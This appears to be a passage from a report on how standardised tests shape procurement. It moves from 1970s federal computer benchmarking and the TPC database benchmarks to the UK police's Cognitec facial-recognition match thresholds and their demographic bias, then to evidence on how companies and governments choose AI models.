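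Brundage and colleagues say auditors' pay should not depend on their findings, and auditing firms should avoid consulting for the companies they audit. They suggest that insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead of the audited company. For example, a levy of 0.5% on $1 billion of AI sales would raise $5 million, enough for about 55 tests at $90,000 each. They don't recommend a particular funding arrangement, because there is little evidence on which works best.

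The benefits agency can avoid the problem for its own purchase by paying the evaluator itself. But officials who have already announced a project may want a good result almost as much as the seller does. The contract could require the evaluator to send its report to the project team and the agency's finance office at the same time, which would make a bad result harder to hide.

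## How far standard tests decide what is bought

A buyer can run a good test and still choose a system because it is cheaper or because staff already use the supplier's software. But buyers have based purchases on standard tests before. In 1982, US federal agencies used benchmarking more than any other technique to choose between computers, according to *Benchmarking*, a report published that year by Congress's auditors, the GAO. It was the only technique that could reliably compare different machines and that vendors generally accepted.

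### Choosing computers in the 1970s

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) described good practice in its *Guidelines for Benchmarking ADP Systems in the Competitive Procurement Environment* (FIPS PUB 42-1, 1977). ADP, short for automatic data processing, was the government's term for computing. An agency first worked out what the computer would have to do over its whole life, often five to ten years. It then assembled programs and data that represented this work in the right proportions. Each vendor converted the programs for the machine it was offering and ran them while the agency's staff watched and timed the runs. The agency set a maximum time for each run.

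Many of the precautions would suit an AI test. The National Bureau of Standards warned agencies not to pick programs just because they were easy to prepare. It told them to change some of the data at the vendor's site, so that it differed from the data the vendor had practised on. Vendors couldn't rewrite the programs to make them faster, beyond what their standard software did automatically, and they had to certify exactly which hardware and software they had used. If possible, the agency told the vendor whether it had passed before leaving the site.

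Scoring was easy because staff could read the time off a clock and compare the output with a known result. But preparation was expensive because vendors had to convert the programs and tie up machines and staff, and the Bureau expected vendors to recover the cost through higher prices. GAO recommended discouraging benchmarks for computer contracts worth less than $2 million over the system's life (nearly $7 million in today's money), and it lists the recommendation as implemented.

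With language models, the expense of testing has moved from preparation to grading. A vendor no longer has to convert the benefits agency's letters, but a caseworker has to write the reference answers and grade the replies. At $10 per answer and $4 per grade, a test of 1,000 letters costs the agency $14,000 for one system. That is 0.7% of a $2 million contract, so cost is now a much weaker reason to skip the test.

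### Databases and faces

Companies that sold database systems used to advertise speeds from tests they had designed themselves. In 1988, eight of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on common tests. The TPC fixed the tasks and made vendors publish the price of the tested system along with its speed, so buyers could compare the cost of a given amount of work.

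Vendors still tuned their products to the tests. In 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database purely to raise its score on TPC-A, a test based on bank transactions. Oracle answered that it had followed the rules, and the TPC then banned such "benchmark specials". A few years later, the TPC had to replace another test, TPC-D, because databases could by then compute the answers to its published questions in advance.

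NIST avoids much of this problem in its facial recognition tests by having developers send in their software and running it on photographs it keeps private. Its 2019 report gave false positive and false negative rates for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Vendors evidently think customers look at these results. Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing* describes Cognitec advertising its results from a round that covered 203 algorithms.

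Buyers could use these tests because the task was stable and everyone agreed on what to measure. A bank transfer is much the same job at every bank, and a face search either finds the right person or doesn't. The tests that lasted also kept vendors from preparing answers in advance. The benefits agency can do this by keeping its letters private, but its task is less standard. Another agency's letters involve different laws, and two caseworkers at the same agency may disagree about what makes a good reply.

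### The UK police and the match threshold

British police had a standard test with an agreed metric, but the results still left them with a difficult decision. Police can use software from Cognitec to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had bought the software and upgraded it in 2021. In the ministry's tests the following year, the software found seven times as many correct matches as before, but it also produced more false matches for women than for men.

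The Home Office then asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for an independent test. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, with some police cadets. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

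The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the threshold is the score a pair must reach to count as a possible match. A higher threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones.

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
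| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The averages hide large differences between groups.

| Group | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |

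At 0.80, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women. That ratio is very uncertain, because the 82 White women account for only about 800 of the searches, so their 0.1% rate probably comes from a single false match. But the difference between the groups is far too large to be chance. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

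A false match harms the person whose custody photograph is wrongly picked from the database, who may now come under suspicion, rather than the person in the suspect's picture. The software usually picks someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in that picture, so Black women in the database face most of this risk.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its own documents that the change had reduced the bias, but said it had "a significant negative impact on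 operational effectiveness".

That means forces lost 420 possible matches in every 1,000 searches, counting both right and wrong ones. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every 100. There are two likely reasons why the police lost so many more. Many of the lost matches may have been false, in which case losing them was an improvement. Or blurred pictures from security cameras may get lower scores than the laboratory's clear ones, so the higher threshold removed many correct matches as well.

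The police could have found out which reason mattered more by rerunning, at both thresholds, the searches from old cases in which other evidence had since identified the suspect. Without such a check, they could tell how many leads they had lost but not how many of those leads pointed to the right person.

The laboratory's results also suggest a compromise threshold of 0.85. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women, half of whom are in the database. At 0.80, the software finds about 497 of the 500 and returns a false match for about 50 of the others. At 0.85, it finds 490 and returns about six false matches, so police lose seven correct matches but avoid more than 40 false ones. At 0.90, it returns no false matches but finds only about 450 of the women. It also becomes unequal in a different way, finding 99% of Asian men but only 83% of Black men.

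These figures aren't enough to determine the right threshold for the real system. Its database is about 100 times larger, which gives every face more chances to resemble a stranger's, and its ethnic mix is different. The National Physical Laboratory says the threshold may also need adjusting for picture quality. It also found that who police choose to search for can affect the balance of false matches more than the software's bias does.

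The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that when the right person is in the database, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the groups differ clearly.

The Home Office relies on people to catch the errors. A trained operator and an investigator must both look at a possible match and find other evidence before acting on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match isn't evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a few cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective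 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises their report. The laboratory had tested only the software, not how well these human checks worked.

Outsiders had little chance to question the choice of threshold. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. In November 2026, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

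The Home Office also bought an algorithm from Idemia and had the National Physical Laboratory test it. The Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. A newer Cognitec product might also have given better results. The police were using version 5.5, while version 5.9 contained a 2025 algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST's public results showed that Cognitec's algorithms had improved since 2018, but such results don't help people whose photographs are still processed by an old version.

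Other police forces have used test results in different ways. The National Physical Laboratory had earlier tested software from NEC and found that Black people were more likely to be falsely matched at thresholds of 0.58 and below. At 0.6, the chance of a false match was one in 6,000. South Wales Police cited the study to help justify using facial recognition again, according to ID Tech Wire. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans crowds in real time, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

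### How companies choose AI models

There is much less evidence on how buyers choose language models. The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main survey results come from the 86 people whose agents were already in use or in a pilot. Thirteen companies funded the research through gifts, including Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell AI. Some of the researchers work at IBM.

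The teams tried the most powerful models they could get and kept the one that worked best in their own product. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly from the leading developers. Price seems to have mattered little, because running the model cost almost nothing compared with paying the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. The three teams that used open models had special reasons, such as a very large volume of work or rules against sending sensitive data outside the company.

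Most teams tried models out without a formal test. Fifteen of the 20 had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on users' comments, monitoring of the product in use, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The other five built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as support tickets. Test sets were scarce partly because some teams needed months to collect and label their data, and partly because some vendors adapt their product so much for each client that one test wouldn't fit them all.

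The survey results were similar. Of the 31 people who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% had people check the output and 52% used an AI grader. Pan and colleagues write in their summary that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is only the share who used it. Only 39% had compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to replace. Many of the others therefore couldn't say whether the agent did the job better than before, although some said that no meaningful comparison existed.

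The study has several limits as evidence about buyers. Its subjects bought a model and built the rest themselves, whereas the benefits agency would probably buy a finished system. The researchers found many of the subjects through their own contacts. Even if the 20 teams were a random sample, the true share without a test set could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. The study also covers only agents that reached a pilot or went into use, so it can't show whether careful testing makes a project more likely to succeed. It is also a year old, though there is no obvious reason why better models would have made expert answers easier to collect.

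Teams don't always switch when a new model scores higher. Some kept old models running beside new ones because their instructions and checks depended on how the old model behaved. To switch completely, such a team would have to repair everything the new model breaks, and no public benchmark measures how much work that takes.

A buyer deciding whether to renew a contract may reasonably give more weight to falling use than to a rising test score. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies adopt AI, points out that an agent can pass every benchmark while its intended users abandon it.

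### What else decides government purchases

Federal AI contracts have grown significantly, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). Spending records list the winner and value of each contract but not how the bidders scored, so they offer only indirect evidence about testing. In summer 2025, for example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Since all four had the same ceiling, the Pentagon probably wasn't using a test to pick the best model, but bought access to all of them and left the choice for later.

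Published tenders can be more revealing because they often state how many points each criterion is worth. Ontario's tender for AI scribes gave accuracy less than 4% of the points, but one tender can't show how common such weightings are.

A low price can decide a purchase before anyone runs a test. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and Google soon offered its own for 47 cents. A $14,000 test seems hard to justify for a $1 product, so an agency may accept the offer and see whether staff like it.

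Choosing a free AI system over a paid one could be an expensive mistake for a benefits agency. Suppose the agency sends 50,000 letters a year and the paid system charges $0.50 per letter, so the free one saves $25,000. If the free system gets 3% of letters wrong, the paid one gets 1% wrong, and the letters go out unchecked, the free system makes 1,000 more mistakes a year. At $200 each, those mistakes cost $200,000. The saving appears in the budget straight away, but the agency can't see the loss unless it measures the error rates. A temporary discount can also influence later purchases, because by the time the price rises, staff have learned one product and connected it to their files.

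Security rules also limit the choice. A cloud service generally has to pass a government security review, called FedRAMP, before a federal agency can use it, and the review has often taken a year or more. The agency therefore compares only approved products, which may not include the best model for its letters. Already approved suppliers have an advantage unrelated to how well their models write.

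Buyers and developers can also disagree about what a model may be used for. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic challenged the government in court. The dispute was about the terms of use, so a better test score wouldn't have resolved it. An agency that had carefully chosen Claude would have had to look for a replacement.

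Speed is a formal criterion at the Pentagon, which wants vendors to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. This makes sense because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a two-month review would finish just as the next model came out.

But the criterion measures how fast a vendor delivers a model, not how well the model works. It favours companies that already have approval to run models on the Pentagon's secure networks. It also conflicts with the choice of some of the company teams, who kept old models because the new ones broke their products. The Pentagon could move quickly and still be careful by keeping a set of test cases ready and running them on each new model in the first few days. Otherwise, the 30-day rule will encourage officials to install models before testing them.

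### Which decisions the tests influence

The evidence best supports the view that tests play a modest role by helping buyers choose among the few models that remain after price, security rules and contract terms have ruled out the others. This evidence comes mainly from companies that build their own agents, and most of the tests they use are informal trials. Little public evidence shows that test results often decide which supplier wins the contract when governments buy finished AI products.

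Public scores probably help buyers choose a shortlist. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed started with the most powerful models they could get, so they must have had some way to identify them. Benchmark scores are an obvious way, but a developer's reputation or an existing cloud contract would have led many of the teams to the same few companies. The researchers didn't ask them to separate these reasons.

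The evidence is weakest for acceptance tests. Under the 1977 guidelines, agencies were expected to tell a computer vendor plainly whether it had passed, and the same practice would work for AI. GSA's contract clause now gives agencies the right to run tests, but it is hard to find published examples of a government refusing an AI system because it missed an agreed pass mark. The British police got detailed results by ethnicity and sex about three years after the 2021 upgrade. By then forces already depended on the software, so the results were much harder to act on than they would have been before the purchase.

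Tests also help organisations justify choices they have already made, as the study of NEC's software did for South Wales Police. The study is a legitimate reason to continue if the force uses the software at the setting the laboratory tested. The public can check this only if the force publishes the setting, and the national police database shows that settings are not always published.

Governments could provide much better evidence by publishing every bidder's price, test score and total points after each award. If researchers collected these for 50 contracts and found that the system with the best test score had won 40, they would still have to check how often that system was also the cheapest or came from the existing supplier. Contracts where the best-scoring system cost more than its rivals would be the most informative, because the buyer had to decide how much the extra accuracy was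 worth.
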